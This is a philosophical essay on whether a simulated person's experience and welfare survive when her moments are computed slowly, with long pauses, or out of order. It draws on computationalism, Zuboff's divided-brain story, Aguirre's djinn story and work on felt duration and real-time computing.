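# Simulating a life with its moments computed far apart or out of order: does it preserve what matters?

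## The question and the argument for equivalence

A simulated life is one that a computer calculates, state by state, from a description of a person and her surroundings. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone would experience such a life. If someone would, does it matter when the computer calculates each state, and in what order?

Suppose a computer simulates one day of a person's life straight through, from waking to falling asleep. A second computer simulates the same day in pieces. It starts with part of the late afternoon, stands idle for a century, simulates part of the morning, stands idle for another century, and so on until the day is complete. Each piece has the same content as the matching piece of the first run, so in the afternoon the person remembers a breakfast that the second computer will not simulate for another three hundred years. It seems that she would notice nothing,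 and that her day would be as good or as bad as before. Someone who thinks minds are computations can argue for this from four premises, but there are reasons to doubt each of them.

### States, steps and a life of five moments

A simulation of this kind has a state, a rule and a time step. The state is a complete record of everything the simulation keeps track of at one instant, in practice a very long list of numbers. The rule turns each state into the next, and the time step is the simulated time between them. *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (Moravec, 1998) describes a weather simulation as a program that keeps transforming numbers into other numbers, whether or not a second program draws clouds from them. The programmer picks the time step, and some methods can skip the states in between. In *a simulacrum of revenge*, a story about a djinn that simulates a human being to make them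 suffer, the djinn finds a way to get the state at any time directly, and could space the states nanoseconds, seconds or minutes apart.

The standard abstract model of step-by-step computation is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. A scanner moves along a tape of cells. At each step, a fixed table determines whether the scanner writes, erases or moves, and which state it enters next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that the outcome depends only on the symbol in the current cell and the scanner's current state. The model doesn't specify how long a step takes. The table also covers combinations of symbol and state that may never come up in a given run, so it specifies what the machine would have done as well as what it does. A system's counterfactual structure is what it would have done if its state or input had been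 different.

Five moments, M1 to M5, can represent a whole day. A moment is one computed state of the simulated person, or a short run of such states, though how short it can be is disputed. The moments have values of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, according to how good or bad they are for the person, so the day starts badly, ends well and adds up to 3. The first computer produces the moments in order from M1 to M5. The second produces them in the order M4, M2, M5, M1, M3, and after each of the first four it computes nothing for the simulation for a century. Such a change in when, or in what order, a computer produces the moments is a rearrangement if the content of each moment stays the same.

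| Years since the second run began | Moment | Place in the simulated day | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | M4 | fourth | 2 |
| 100 | M2 | second | −1 |
| 200 | M5 | fifth | 3 |
| 300 | M1 | first | −2 |
| 400 | M3 | third | 1 |

The years in the left-hand column are in external time, the time of the world that contains the computer. Internal time is the time of the simulated life, shown by the kitchen clock. Lewis (1976) drew a similar distinction in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* to explain how a traveller's departure and arrival could be separated by two unequal amounts of time. He distinguished external time from the traveller's personal time, which is roughly what the traveller's wristwatch measures. An hour may pass on the watch while more than an hour passes outside. But an ordinary wristwatch runs throughout the journey, and its later readings come from its earlier ones, whereas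 in the shuffled run the clock in M4 shows late afternoon although the second computer has never run it through a morning.

The two times give two orders. The order of computing is the order in which the computer produces the moments, by the clock of its own world. The lived order is the order in which the simulated person goes through them, if there is a fact about that. In the order of computing, the welfare of the shuffled day goes 2, −1, 3, −2, 1. In internal time, it rises through −2, −1, 1, 2, 3. Someone who concludes that the second computer has given the person a jagged day, with its best moment in the middle, has mistaken the order of computing for the lived order.

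It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that the person must live through M1 to M5 in that order because she remembers M1 in M4. Perhaps she must, but in the second run M4 existed three centuries before M1, and nothing that happened in M1 helped to bring M4 about. In the online discussion of *timeless flow of consciousness* (2020), one contributor suspects that, on a computational theory of mind, the causal order of events might define an objective internal time. If it does, breaking the causal chain between the moments also puts the lived order in doubt.

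### What computationalism claims and what it leaves open

The computational theory, in its shortest form, holds that the mind is a computing system (Colombo 2026, *Computational Theory of Mind*). Its support comes partly from the success of artificial systems at learning, reasoning and language tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the classical theory as a family of views about core mental processes such as reasoning and decision-making. Defenders of these views mean literally that the mind is a computing system, and they think that neurons, silicon chips or pulleys and levers could all carry out the same computation.

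A machine's success at reasoning is evidence about reasoning, not about experience. Someone could accept that reasoning is computation and still doubt that pain is. The argument about rearranged lives needs a stronger form of computationalism, on which having a given experience consists in carrying out a given computation, whatever the hardware, or the computation at least fixes the experience. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) discuss a closely related view, "computational functionalism", in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. Following the philosopher David Chalmers, they point out that even a dualist, who takes consciousness to be something over and above the physical world, could hold that a law of nature makes the right organization sufficient for consciousness. So the argument does not require an experience to be a computation, only that the same computation always comes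 with the same experience.

Computationalists disagree about when two computations are the same. Bubble sort and merge sort both put a list in order, but by different steps. They are the same computation if only the mapping from inputs to outputs matters, but different computations if the algorithm matters too, as Campero and colleagues say that Chalmers and others hold. The first view makes it easier to count a simulation run out of order as the same computation, because the steps between input and output don't matter. The second view leaves open whether the order of the steps is part of the algorithm.

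They also disagree about implementation, the relation a physical system must have to an abstract computation to count as carrying it out. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that there is no intrinsic and non-trivial answer, so which computation a thing performs depends on the observer. Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini look for the answer in the system's causes, its counterfactual structure or its mechanism. The dispute can be set aside for an ordinary simulation, because M3 leads to M4 by the rule and either kind of account can count the run as an implementation. It becomes relevant when the moments are shuffled, because M3 then comes last and leads to no other moment.

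### Experience, survival and welfare

Whether a rearrangement preserves "what matters" depends on what the phrase means. It could mean experience, which is what the life is like from the inside. It could mean survival, which is whether the person in M5 is the one who lived through M1, or whether somebody who once had a biological brain lives on in the simulation. Or it could mean welfare, which is how well or badly the life goes for the person living it.

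In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen describes a case in which tiny probes record all of Simone's neural activity from birth, down to the molecular level. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate her life several times, running the same computations at different speeds, so that one run finishes in under an hour and another takes decades. If the hardware makes no difference, each run produces a new person who has exactly the experiences Simone had. Her experiences recur, but on this description she does not survive. Mogensen also distinguishes the phenomenal component of lifetime welfare, which depends only on a person's conscious states. According to hedonism, the view that welfare consists only in how pleasant or unpleasant experiences are, this component is all there is to lifetime welfare. Other theories add further goods, such as the fulfilment of desires.

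Questions about survival can turn into questions about how many people there are. In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, Shiller (2025) considers how large banks of processors interweave the computations for many chatbot replies. Assuming that each computation would give rise to consciousness if it ran alone, Shiller draws on the literature about personal identity and finds two coherent options for the interwoven case. Either the cluster contains many minds or it contains at most one, and Shiller sees no clear way to choose. The shuffled day would raise the same problem if the second computer spent the century between M4 and M2 simulating other people's days instead of standing idle.

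### The four premises

The equivalence argument leaves survival aside and aims at experience and welfare.

1. *The experience premise.* The computation fixes the experience.
2. *The timing premise.* States and transitions define a computation; elapsed time does not.
3. *The same-computation premise.* A rearranged run carries out the same computation as the original run.
4. *The welfare premise.* The experience fixes the welfare.

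If all four premises hold, the shuffled day contains the same experience as the straight one and is still worth 3 to the person. The conclusion follows even without the timing premise, which is included to make the same-computation premise believable but supports it only in part. If duration is not part of a computation, a computer that computes M1, stops for a century and then computes M2 has left nothing out. Changing the order raises a further problem, because a computation does include the transitions from one state to the next. The second computer produced M4 four centuries before M3, and no claim about elapsed time can settle whether it ever made the transition from M3 to M4.

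**The experience premise** has opponents who reject computationalism altogether. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) argues that symbolic computation is a description, not an intrinsic physical process. The description depends on a mapmaker, an experiencing agent who sorts continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states, so the paper concludes that computation cannot produce experience. This objection applies to ordered and shuffled runs alike, because if running a computation never suffices for experience, the computation gives no reason to attribute experience to either. Computationalists face a different difficulty when the pieces are very short. A microsecond of the afternoon seems too brief to be an experience of anything, yet the day is made up entirely of such pieces.

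**The timing premise** is harder to accept when a simulation runs slowly or with long gaps. In its favour, *The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020) argues that a computer could run a closed simulation with conscious inhabitants as slowly as one likes. The inhabitants can judge the passage of time only against other events in their own world, so they could not detect an overall slowing. The paper's example is a Turing machine with a wind-driven head that ticks boxes on a very long tape. Moravec had gone further, allowing for simulations that run intermittently or even backwards.

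But being unable to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none. Mogensen compares six minutes of pain with one minute of pain plus false memories of the five minutes before. At the end, both sufferers have the same evidence about what they went through, but the one with six real minutes of pain has had a worse time. Defenders of the argument from Turing machines reason that nothing in the model corresponds to elapsed time, so elapsed time cannot matter to a mind that is such a computation, or to the felt part of its welfare. Mogensen replies that they are treating a known limitation of the model as a strength, since experience unfolds in time and a model without time is presumably incomplete. His reply seems right, but it does not yet tell us what difference a century between M1 and M2 would make to the person.

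Bennett (2026) raises a more specific challenge in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, arguing that consciousness depends on when a system computes as well as on what it computes. For example, a moment of experience might have two ingredients, a colour and a sound. A lenient condition requires each to occur at some step within a short window, while a strict one requires both to occur at the same step. If the colour occurs at one step and the sound at the next, a window covering both steps meets only the lenient condition. In the published version, Bennett calls the strict position Chord and the lenient one Arpeggio. He favours Chord because loss of consciousness often goes with a breakdown of synchrony in the brain. But synchrony and mutual influence tend to occur together in a brain, so this evidence does not clearly show which one matters. If Chord is true, a strictly sequential computer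 cannot host an experience that needs two simultaneous contributors. Chord restricts timing only within a moment, so it alone would not rule out centuries between M4 and M2, as long as each is whole.

Once the order changes, the argument depends mostly on **the same-computation premise**. Some reordering is ordinary. Campero and colleagues observe that translating a program from one kind of machine to another can change the order in which instructions run, and they think a computationalist could hold that such things matter to consciousness without betraying the spirit of the view. Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* takes reordering much further and applies it to a simulated man's successive states. It is then hard to explain how a computer gets to M4 without M3. One possibility is that it stored M4 during an earlier run. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* considers a simulation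 in which the next frame may come either from the transition rule or from memory. A run made up entirely of stored states is a replay, in which the computer loads each state in turn without computing it from the one before.

Campero and colleagues report the natural reason for denying that a replay carries out the computation. A device that once outputs 9 when given 3 and 3 is multiplying only if it would also have given the right answer for other numbers, and a replay fails that test. The reply is that experience presumably depends on what does happen, and a replay can go through the same states as the run it copies. A computationalist who denies that the replay produces the experience must therefore explain how things the computer never did, and was never going to do, could affect how the afternoon felt. The problem is even harder for scattered states with no machine connecting them.

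**The welfare premise** is easiest for a hedonist to defend, but even a hedonist has to decide what counts as the same experience. If two pains can be the same experience while one lasts longer by an outside clock, then Mogensen's doubts count against the welfare premise. If duration is part of the experience, they count against the claim that the computation determines the experience. For the five moments, the premise also relies on adding up their values, which gives 3 in any order. Someone who thinks a day is better if it improves as it goes along will need more than the sum, and will first have to know whether to put the values in the order they were computed or the order they were lived.

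## Two test stories: a divided brain and a simulated revenge

Each change that turns a day simulated in order into one simulated out of order can look harmless on its own. If a short pause makes no difference to the person, it is hard to see why a slightly longer one would. Two works of fiction make one small change after another until almost nothing physical remains to produce the experience. Arnold Zuboff's story does this to a brain, and Anthony Aguirre's does it to a simulation.

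### A brain shared among billions

Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) describes a rich young man whose body is rotting, except for his nervous system. His scientist friends put his brain in a nutrient bath and connect it to a machine that can make its neurons fire in any pattern. They all accept what they call the neural theory of experience, which says that the state of a person's nervous system determines what that person experiences. They disagree about whether the firing causes the experience or is the experience, but on either view the right pattern is enough. If his brain fires as it would if he were looking through a hole in a frozen pond, he has the experience of looking through one.

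One night a drunk watchman falls and his arm lands in the bath, splitting the brain into its two hemispheres. Healing would take two months, so the friends plan to join the severed neurons with tiny wires. A colleague named Cassander points out that this would drop another condition of ordinary experience, the proximity of the two halves. The friends have already dropped the body and the pond, which they considered only the usual means of getting the right neural activity, and Cassander asks whether proximity might be more than a means. The others reply that the man could not know that wires connected his hemispheres, because nothing in the structures responsible for speech or thought would record it. If they attached a mouth to the brain, he would tell them how much fun he was having.

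The wires prove impractical because impulses would take slightly longer to cross than in an intact brain, which would garble the pattern. Radio has the same problem. So the friends fit the cut face of each hemisphere with a cartridge, programmed in advance to deliver the impulses that the other hemisphere would have sent, at the right times. This drops *actual causal connection*, since neither hemisphere now affects the other. Cassander is more worried than before, but he gets the same answer, that a neuron cannot register whether its impulse came from another neuron or from a program.

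Once nothing passes between the halves, they no longer seem to need to run at the same time. One laboratory can play its half of an experience one day, and a laboratory across town can play the other half on another. Cassander calls the condition they have lost *synchronization*, and the others answer that neither half could register when the other runs. They also give up *topology*, the arrangement of the halves facing each other.

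Running the halves on different days is similar to what happens in the shuffled day, but Zuboff's scientists split each moment in half. The second computer in the five-moment example computes each moment whole, but at a different time. Bennett's Chord would therefore count against the divided brain but not against the shuffled day.

Ten centuries later, billions of people want to take part in the project, so each neuron has its own bath, cartridge and operator. When critics suggest keeping the neurons in their original arrangement, the operators ask how a single neuron could register where it is. But they still fire the neurons in the original order and with the original timing, though nobody has argued for this. If two halves of a brain can run on different days, by the same reasoning each neuron could fire whenever its operator liked. Zuboff suggests that the requirement returned because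 programming the impulses would have become absurd without it.

Two operators, both named Spoilar, undermine the project. One of them has just replaced his worn-out neuron with a new one of the same kind. This drops the condition of *neural identity*, which even the later Cassanders hardly defended, since ordinary metabolism replaces the matter in a neuron. Then a neighbour's bath breaks, and Spoilar realizes that his own neuron is of the same type as the lost one and could also do its job. The operators have already agreed that position doesn't matter, so his bath can stay where it is, and the neuron can fire once for each experience. By the same reasoning, one neuron of each type could stand in for all the others of its type by firing repeatedly. And since a neuron could not register repetition or the order of its firings, each type needs to fire only once. That single set of firings, which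 happens in any ordinary head, would realize every possible experience.

The other Spoilar likes to string neurons together. He finds that his neuron can fire in a long chain and in a scheduled experience at the same instant, so he decides that *neural context*, the other neurons connected to it, doesn't matter either. Later, after saboteurs have killed many of the neurons near him, he looks at the operators bending over the damage. Each has billions of neurons in his head, and all the firings that the day's experience needs are already happening there.

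Both men then see that they have lost their reason for believing any of this, because the neural theory is based on observations of brains and laboratories. If a few stray firings are enough for any experience, then experiences of brains and laboratories are no evidence that brains or laboratories exist. The second Spoilar concludes that the theory undermines itself unless Cassander is right "to some extent". The story leaves open which of Cassander's conditions the scientists should have kept.

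### The djinn's shortcuts

*A Simulacrum of Revenge*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, starts from computation instead of neurons. A djinn wants a human to suffer in many ways, over and over, and believes that the computational equivalent of something is as good as the original. It has given up trying to find out which computation the human's brain carries out, but it thinks it doesn't need to know, because an accurate enough simulation of the matter in the brain must carry out the same computation.

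The djinn tries classical physics, then switches to quantum mechanics to be sure of leaving nothing out. It writes down a wavefunction, the quantum description of the human and the surroundings, and uses the Schrödinger equation to calculate how it changes from one time step to the next. It does this for a few seconds of the human's life, and then again with some pain added. At first it regularly picks one branch of the wavefunction, roughly one of the ways events could go, and discards the rest. But it has no good rule for when to do this, so it starts keeping every branch. The extra branches only add more suffering humans, and keeping them makes the mathematics simpler.

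Up to this point, each state has come from the one before. Then the djinn realizes that it can write the human's state as a sum of states of definite energy:

ψ(t) = c₁e^(−iE₁t/ħ)|1⟩ + c₂e^(−iE₂t/ħ)|2⟩ + …

Here |1⟩ and |2⟩ are energy states, E₁ and E₂ are their energies, c₁ and c₂ are complex numbers that give their starting weights, and ħ is a constant of nature. As the time t increases, each weight turns independently at its own fixed rate, like the hand of a clock. Suppose one hand goes round every second and another every two seconds. After 10.25 seconds, the first has made 10¼ turns and the second 5⅛. The djinn can set the hands to those positions and add up the state directly, without finding the state at 10.24 seconds. The hard part is diagonalization, the calculation that finds the energy states, but the djinn only has to do it once.

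With this method the djinn could compute the human's afternoon before the morning. It doesn't try that, because it is already worried about how many moments to compute. If it computes only a tenth of the time steps, does the human suffer a tenth as much? If it computes a single state in which the human remembers suffering, does that count as suffering? It seems unlikely that anyone could experience anything in one time step, but the djinn has no idea how many steps an experience would take.

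The djinn keeps telling itself that the new calculation has to be equivalent to the old one, so it tries to work out whether the suffering begins when it evaluates the time steps, when it finishes the diagonalization, or one step before it finishes. But diagonalization only changes how the state is written, like a change of coordinates, so it shouldn't have any physical effect. This suggests that the suffering exists as soon as the djinn has chosen a state and a Hamiltonian, the mathematical object that fixes how the state evolves, even if it never calculates anything. Then the djinn accidentally imagines a slightly different wavefunction in which the human is extremely happy, and it can't believe that it has just created all that happiness. The story ends with the question of where in this chain of improvements the djinn lost touch with reality.

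A computationalist who counts bubble sort and merge sort as different computations can answer that the djinn's two methods are different too, although the djinn treats them as equivalent because they produce the same states. In the original method, the brain's state at each time step produces its state at the next. The new method handles all the interaction between parts of the brain in the diagonalization, before the djinn computes any later moment, and the weights then turn independently. If experience requires moments that produce one another, the suffering was lost at the diagonalization. A computationalist who cares only about the mapping from inputs to outputs cannot give this answer.

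The djinn's last steps are easier to resist. Changing coordinates doesn't change what they describe, but carrying out a calculation is an event in the djinn's world, and computationalism ties experience to carrying out the computation. So nobody has to accept that merely choosing a state and a Hamiltonian hurts anyone. The worry about the number of time steps is more serious, because it also applies to ordinary step-by-step simulations.

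### What a neuron cannot register

Each time, Zuboff's scientists argue that dropping the condition leaves every neuron firing as it did before. They infer that nothing the man says or thinks will change, and therefore that his experience won't change either.

The scientists' own behaviour suggests that they don't fully believe the argument. When the bath breaks, its operator says that the coming experience will have to occur with one neuron fewer. After the sabotage, Spoilar wonders how the day's first experience will turn out with so many firings missing. But those losses couldn't affect the surviving neurons, because the cartridges keep supplying each one with its scheduled impulses. If a missing neuron can matter to the experience without affecting any other neuron, a day's delay might too. Taken strictly, the argument implies that the scientists could throw away every neuron but one.

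The imagined mouth doesn't help them, because once the cartridges are in place, a program drives the neurons that control the mouth. Those neurons would produce the same cheerful report if the rest of the brain were gone. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, revisit Zuboff's story with a similar case. They imagine recording every action potential, the electrical pulse with which a neuron signals, in the brain of a participant who sees a green light and presses a button to report it. They then imagine forcing the same neurons to fire in the same pattern, overriding any influence the neurons have on one another. The participant presses the button again, but she would do so whether or not she saw green, because the equipment drives her motor neurons too.

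There are better arguments for inferring unchanged experience from unchanged behaviour, and one of them is Zuboff's own. In *What Is a Mind?*, he imagines that a surgeon replaces the left half of a patient's visual cortex, which handles the right side of the visual field, with a gadget that affects the rest of the brain exactly as the original did. In *Thoughts About a Solution to the Mind-Body Problem*, he considers two stories in which the right side now looks strange to the patient. In "A Change Expressed", the patient complains about his vision, which is impossible because the gadget leaves his speech as it would have been. In "A Change Unexpressed", half of his visual field is a mess, but he goes on thinking, talking and moving as if it were normal. Zuboff thinks this is impossible too.

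Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, makes a more cautious argument. He imagines replacing someone's neurons with silicon chips one at a time, while preserving how they affect one another. If the all-silicon system had no experience, then experience would either vanish at a single replacement or fade along the way. If it faded, then someone halfway through, called Joe, would be at a basketball game insisting that the players' uniforms were bright red and yellow while he saw only tepid pink. Chalmers accepts that this may involve no contradiction, but he argues that it is implausible for a rational, conscious being with nothing wrong with him to be so mistaken about his own experience.

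Some philosophers find it less implausible than he does. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) discusses a companion argument in which a person's experience changes markedly while her judgements about it stay the same, and finds it not at all absurd that introspection would miss a real difference. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) reports that Ned Block thinks something is wrong with Joe, namely that his introspection is misfiring. Mogensen adds that ordinary consciousness may consist of separate frames with gaps between them. If so, we would expect people not to notice the gaps, since nobody is there to notice them.

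Even if Chalmers is right, his argument supports the wires, provided they could carry impulses fast enough, but not the cartridges. He argues that experience stays the same wherever functional organization does, and functional organization is how each part's state depends on the earlier states of the others. Wires can preserve that dependence, but programmed cartridges would send the left hemisphere the same impulses whatever the right hemisphere did.

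Zuboff later described a case that casts doubt on the cartridges. In *What Is a Mind?*, he imagines replacing one hemisphere of a brain with an empty shell that, by luck, sends the right impulses to the other. He concludes that the remaining hemisphere would have "mistaken impressions of normality in the whole", while the shell would have no experience. If he is right, the scientists in his story, who meant to give their friend a single experience, may instead have produced two half-brains, each under the illusion that it belonged to a whole one.

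### Which condition should Cassander keep?

Cassander doesn't prove that any of his conditions is necessary. He argues that finding another way to produce a pattern doesn't show that the usual way was only a means of producing it. He is right, but to refuse a step he needs a reason to refuse that one rather than an earlier or later one. In the story he can only mutter about the disruption of some "experiential field".

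Gidon and colleagues imagine forcing the recorded pattern on an intact brain, blocking all its synapses, cutting out the visual cortex and moving it away, then making further cuts until the neurons are scattered. They ask readers to choose the step, if any, at which consciousness is lost. On theories that associate consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field, it can be lost when the tissue is moved, because that alters the field. On integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by the possible cause-and-effect interactions within a system, it is lost at the start, because the forced pattern overrides those interactions. Many other theories, including ones that appeal to the firing of particular neurons or to the broadcasting of information across the brain, give no obvious reason to think it is lost at any step. A requirement of cause and effect could be added to these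 theories, but Gidon and colleagues ask whether it would have any justification beyond avoiding the conclusion that a scattered brain is conscious.

Blackmon (2010), in *Minds and Material Composition*, gives a stronger version of the same worry. He imagines that a computer has isolated each of your neurons in place and makes them all fire exactly as they would have anyway. If experience requires real signals between neurons, you are unconscious. The computer then removes the barriers and cuts its own signals at the same instant. On this view, you suddenly wake up, although no neuron has changed its state or behaviour. Blackmon says such a view looks like "nothing but magic". He compares the change to a woman in San Francisco becoming a widow when her husband dies in New York, without any physical change in her at the time.

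This is the "could not register" argument at its best, but I don't think a computationalist has to be embarrassed by it.

 

A row of dominoes can fall because each one knocks over the next, or because a separate finger pushes each one at the right moment. Every domino falls the same way in both cases, and none carries a trace of the difference. But the row as a whole does something different, and a computation is more like the row than like a single domino because it includes the transitions between its states. The example doesn't explain why experience should depend on such a difference. Blackmon offers one possible explanation, that the signals themselves, or the medium that carries them, are part of what has the experience. On that view, the isolated brain lacks something physical, and Cassander was roughly right when he muttered about a field.

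Someone who insists on causal connection must also say how much of it can be removed. The cartridges at first replace only the links between the hemispheres. Ten centuries of further cutting remove the rest, and no single cut looks decisive. Mogensen deals with a similar series in Chalmers's argument, in which chips gradually replace Joe's neurons. If an experience is one large-scale pattern of brain activity, then as the chips replace neurons it becomes indeterminate whether there is still a brain, and so whether Joe still has his original vivid experience. At no stage does he definitely have a faded one. Cassander could likewise say that after enough cuts it is indeterminate whether the young man sees the pond. This reply assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that the neural activity behind it is holistic, and Mogensen calls both assumptions controversial.

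One can also accept every step and reject the starting point. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) describe the conscious scattered brain as a *reductio ad absurdum*, a conclusion absurd enough to refute the premise that led to it. Blackmon is more hesitant to draw that conclusion from his own scattered minds, because they involve no contradiction and the alternatives may be just as strange. If the ending does refute something, it refutes the scientists' theory that a pattern of firing is enough for experience whatever causes it, a theory that computationalists who require the states to produce one another don't hold.

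Hofstadter and Dennett, who edited the anthology that included the story, ask whether a similar argument would show that publishers need only print the alphabet once. The joke works because letters are interchangeable, as Spoilar's neurons are. The five moments of the simulated day are more like pages. M4 contains a memory of breakfast and M2 doesn't, so neither can replace the other, and shuffling them doesn't lead directly to Spoilar's conclusion. Shuffling would lead there if the moments were cut into pieces small enough to be interchangeable, and the scattered patterns of Greg Egan's "dust theory" raise the same problem.

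Causal connection is the condition a computationalist has most reason to keep. A century's pause between M1 and M2 preserves this connection, but producing M4 first breaks it, unless the computer has already worked through the earlier moments in some form.

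## Slow running and long gaps between moments

A computer can run M1 to M5 in their original order but spread them over any length of external time. Each moment still comes from the one before, so the run keeps the causal connection between them. Anyone who still objects must reject the timing premise, that states and transitions, not elapsed time, define a computation.

### Three ways to take longer

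A simulation can take longer because it is slowed, delayed, or stopped. In a slowed run, every physical step in the computer takes longer. Signals might move through the processor at a thousandth of their usual speed, with everything else in the machine slowed by the same factor. In a delayed run, each step happens at full speed, but the computer sits idle before starting the next. In a stopped run, an operator saves the current state, switches the machine off, and loads the state again years later.

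Slowing and delay are easy to confuse. A commenter on *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's forum summary of his paper on felt duration, points out that lowering a processor's clock speed produces delay rather than slowing. Signals cross the chip as fast as before, but the gap before the next tick is longer.

Let s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on be the states and F the rule, so that sₙ₊₁ = F(sₙ). A run adds a timetable, which gives the time tₙ at which the computer starts step n. If a step normally takes a time τ, the timetables are:

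- ordinary run: tₙ = nτ
- run slowed by a factor k: tₙ = nkτ
- run with a delay d after each step: tₙ = n(τ + d)
- run with one stop of length D after step m: tₙ = nτ up to step m, and nτ + D from then on

The rule and the order of the states are the same in all four. The slowed and delayed timetables are identical if k equals 1 + d/τ. Suppose a step normally takes a millisecond and the computer starts one step a day. Then k is 86.4 million, the number of milliseconds in a day. A slowed computer spends the whole day on each step, while a delayed one works for a millisecond and then does nothing until the next day. This difference doesn't appear in the timetable, but it will matter for welfare.

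### A definition without a clock

A configuration of a Turing machine consists of the symbols on the tape and the scanner's position and state. A computation is the sequence of configurations that follows from the first one. This definition specifies the order of the configurations but not how much time passes between them. Slowing the machine or pausing it between configurations leaves the sequence unchanged, so by this definition the machine carries out the same computation.

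The definition also implies that the simulated person could not notice a century passing between the computation of M1 and M2. She could detect the gap only if it changed something in M2, and the rule calculates M2 from M1 alone. Her heartbeat, her kitchen clock and her impression of how long breakfast took are all part of the state, so the gap does not affect them.

It doesn't follow that timing is irrelevant to her experience. Paul Schweizer, of the University of Edinburgh, points out that Turing machines are mathematical abstractions that don't exist in real time or space, and that something physical has to realize one before it can compute anything. Campero and colleagues compare a computer running an algorithm with a description of the same algorithm on a wall. Both preserve the order of the state transitions, but they seem to differ in an important sense. A complete printout of the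 simulated day would also have M1 to M5 in the right order, and few computationalists would expect it to feel anything. They already require the steps to take place, but that doesn't commit them to requiring any particular speed.

### Sleep, anaesthesia and a stop in the middle of a pain

A person in dreamless sleep has no experiences for hours, and a patient under general anaesthesia may have none for a whole afternoon, but these gaps don't seem to make the experiences before and after them any worse. Pausing the simulation for a century between M1 and M2 seems even less disruptive. The patient wakes up groggy and finds that time has passed, whereas the simulated person's clock shows no missing time and M2 is exactly as it would have been without the pause.

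The sleeper's brain works all night, while the stopped computer does nothing. This physical difference may affect whether the same person wakes up, but it's hard to see how it could change what M1 or M2 is like. The comparison instead fails because sleep shows only that a life can have gaps between experiences, not that a single experience can contain one. A computer can stop halfway through the word "breakfast" and continue with the second syllable a century later.

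Campero and colleagues quote a passage in which Shiller imagines someone stopping a computation partway through an experience and restarting it a thousand years later. Shiller asks whether the experience lasted the whole time or the simulated person felt nothing for those thousand years.

Suppose the experience is a stab of pain that lasts throughout the stop. Then the person is in pain for a thousand years while the machine is off and nothing in it changes. If nobody ever switches it on again, a defender of this answer has to say either that she stays in pain for as long as the stored state lasts, or that she wasn't in pain during the stop after all. Neither option is attractive, and it fits computationalism better to say that she feels nothing during the stop, because the machine isn't computing anything.

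But this answer also applies to much shorter waits. Shiller's second question is whether the experiences of a computer whose clock ticks once in a thousand years, and which sits motionless for centuries between ticks, would "be periodic". An ordinary processor also waits for part of each tick, though for less than a billionth of a second. If waiting means no experience, the experience of a digital mind on ordinary hardware stops and restarts billions of times a second. A computationalist could say that only long waits interrupt an experience, but the definition of a computation doesn't specify how long a wait has to be. Shiller's *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness* (2023) concludes that such details should significantly lower the probability most people give to consciousness in digital systems with current designs.

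Flickering isn't absurd in itself. Mogensen considers the possibility that human pain consists of brief bursts with unnoticed gaps between them. But he points out that evidence for sudden changes in what people experience is not evidence for gaps. Consciousness might work like a liquid crystal display, which holds each picture until the next one replaces it. A computer's memory also holds each state until the next one replaces it, so the pain could continue through the wait if being in a state is enough for an experience, but not if experience requires carrying out the steps.

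If she feels nothing during the stop, the stab of pain has two parts a thousand years apart. When the computer resumes, she will report one uninterrupted stab. Her report is better evidence than the one from the imagined mouth in Zuboff's story, because here the first part of the pain helped cause it. But she still makes it afterwards, and it can't settle whether the two parts were one experience or two that fit together. This may not matter much to a hedonist, because if both parts hurt as much as they would have without the stop, the amount of pain is the same either way.

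### Computations that can be late

Some computers fail if they run at the wrong speed. Ritchie and Klein, in *Computing in the nick of time* (2023), describe how the Atari 2600, an early home games console, drew the maze in Pac-Man. The console had no dedicated video memory, so its program had to change the picture while the television was drawing it. The television's electron beam drew a line every 63.6 microseconds, and the program had to replace the graphics for the left half of the screen just before the beam reached the right half. The same instructions in the same order would have ruined the picture if they had run too early or too late.

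Ritchie and Klein conclude that in real-time computing, correct timing is part of the task. Engineers distinguish three kinds of deadline. If a hard deadline is missed, the whole system fails. A result that misses a firm deadline is useless, and one that misses a soft deadline becomes less useful the later it is. Ritchie and Klein argue that the computation can't be kept timeless by writing the deadline into the problem, so that the task is to produce a certain answer at time T, because this states what the machine ought to do without explaining how it predictably does it. They also deny that their argument makes every engineering requirement part of the task. An adding machine can add correctly even if it is ugly and expensive, but nobody can play Pac-Man on a console that misses its deadlines.

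They suggest that the brain is a computer with deadlines too. This is plausible, since a person who sees a ball too late doesn't catch it. But deadlines come from whatever the computer has to keep up with. If a programmer simulates the console and the television together and runs both at a hundredth of their usual speed, the beam slows by the same factor and the maze is still drawn correctly. Similarly, a simulated person whose kitchen slows down with her doesn't miss any deadlines. She would miss them if she were on the telephone to someone outside the simulation, but then the slow running would change the conversation, and with it the content of her moments.

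Ritchie and Klein discuss how to explain what computers do, and they don't claim that a badly timed computation would feel different. But if they are right that elapsed time helps to define some computations, the timing premise is false as a general claim. Its defender can limit it to closed simulations, which have no external deadlines. This narrower premise seems safe as long as the computer slows or stops every part of the simulation together. Delaying only the simulated visual cortex would change which signals coincide, and so could change the content of the moments.

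Campero and colleagues include "physical time matters" among the 14 challenges they classify. They sort these into three levels, according to whether the supposed problem lies in a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithm or its physical makeup. They also rate the force of each challenge from degree 1 to degree 3. If correct, a degree 1 challenge would mean that consciousness depends on something other than computational structure, or on something in addition to it, but would not rule out conscious digital systems. A degree 2 challenge would make such systems unlikely in practice, and a degree 3 challenge would make them impossible.

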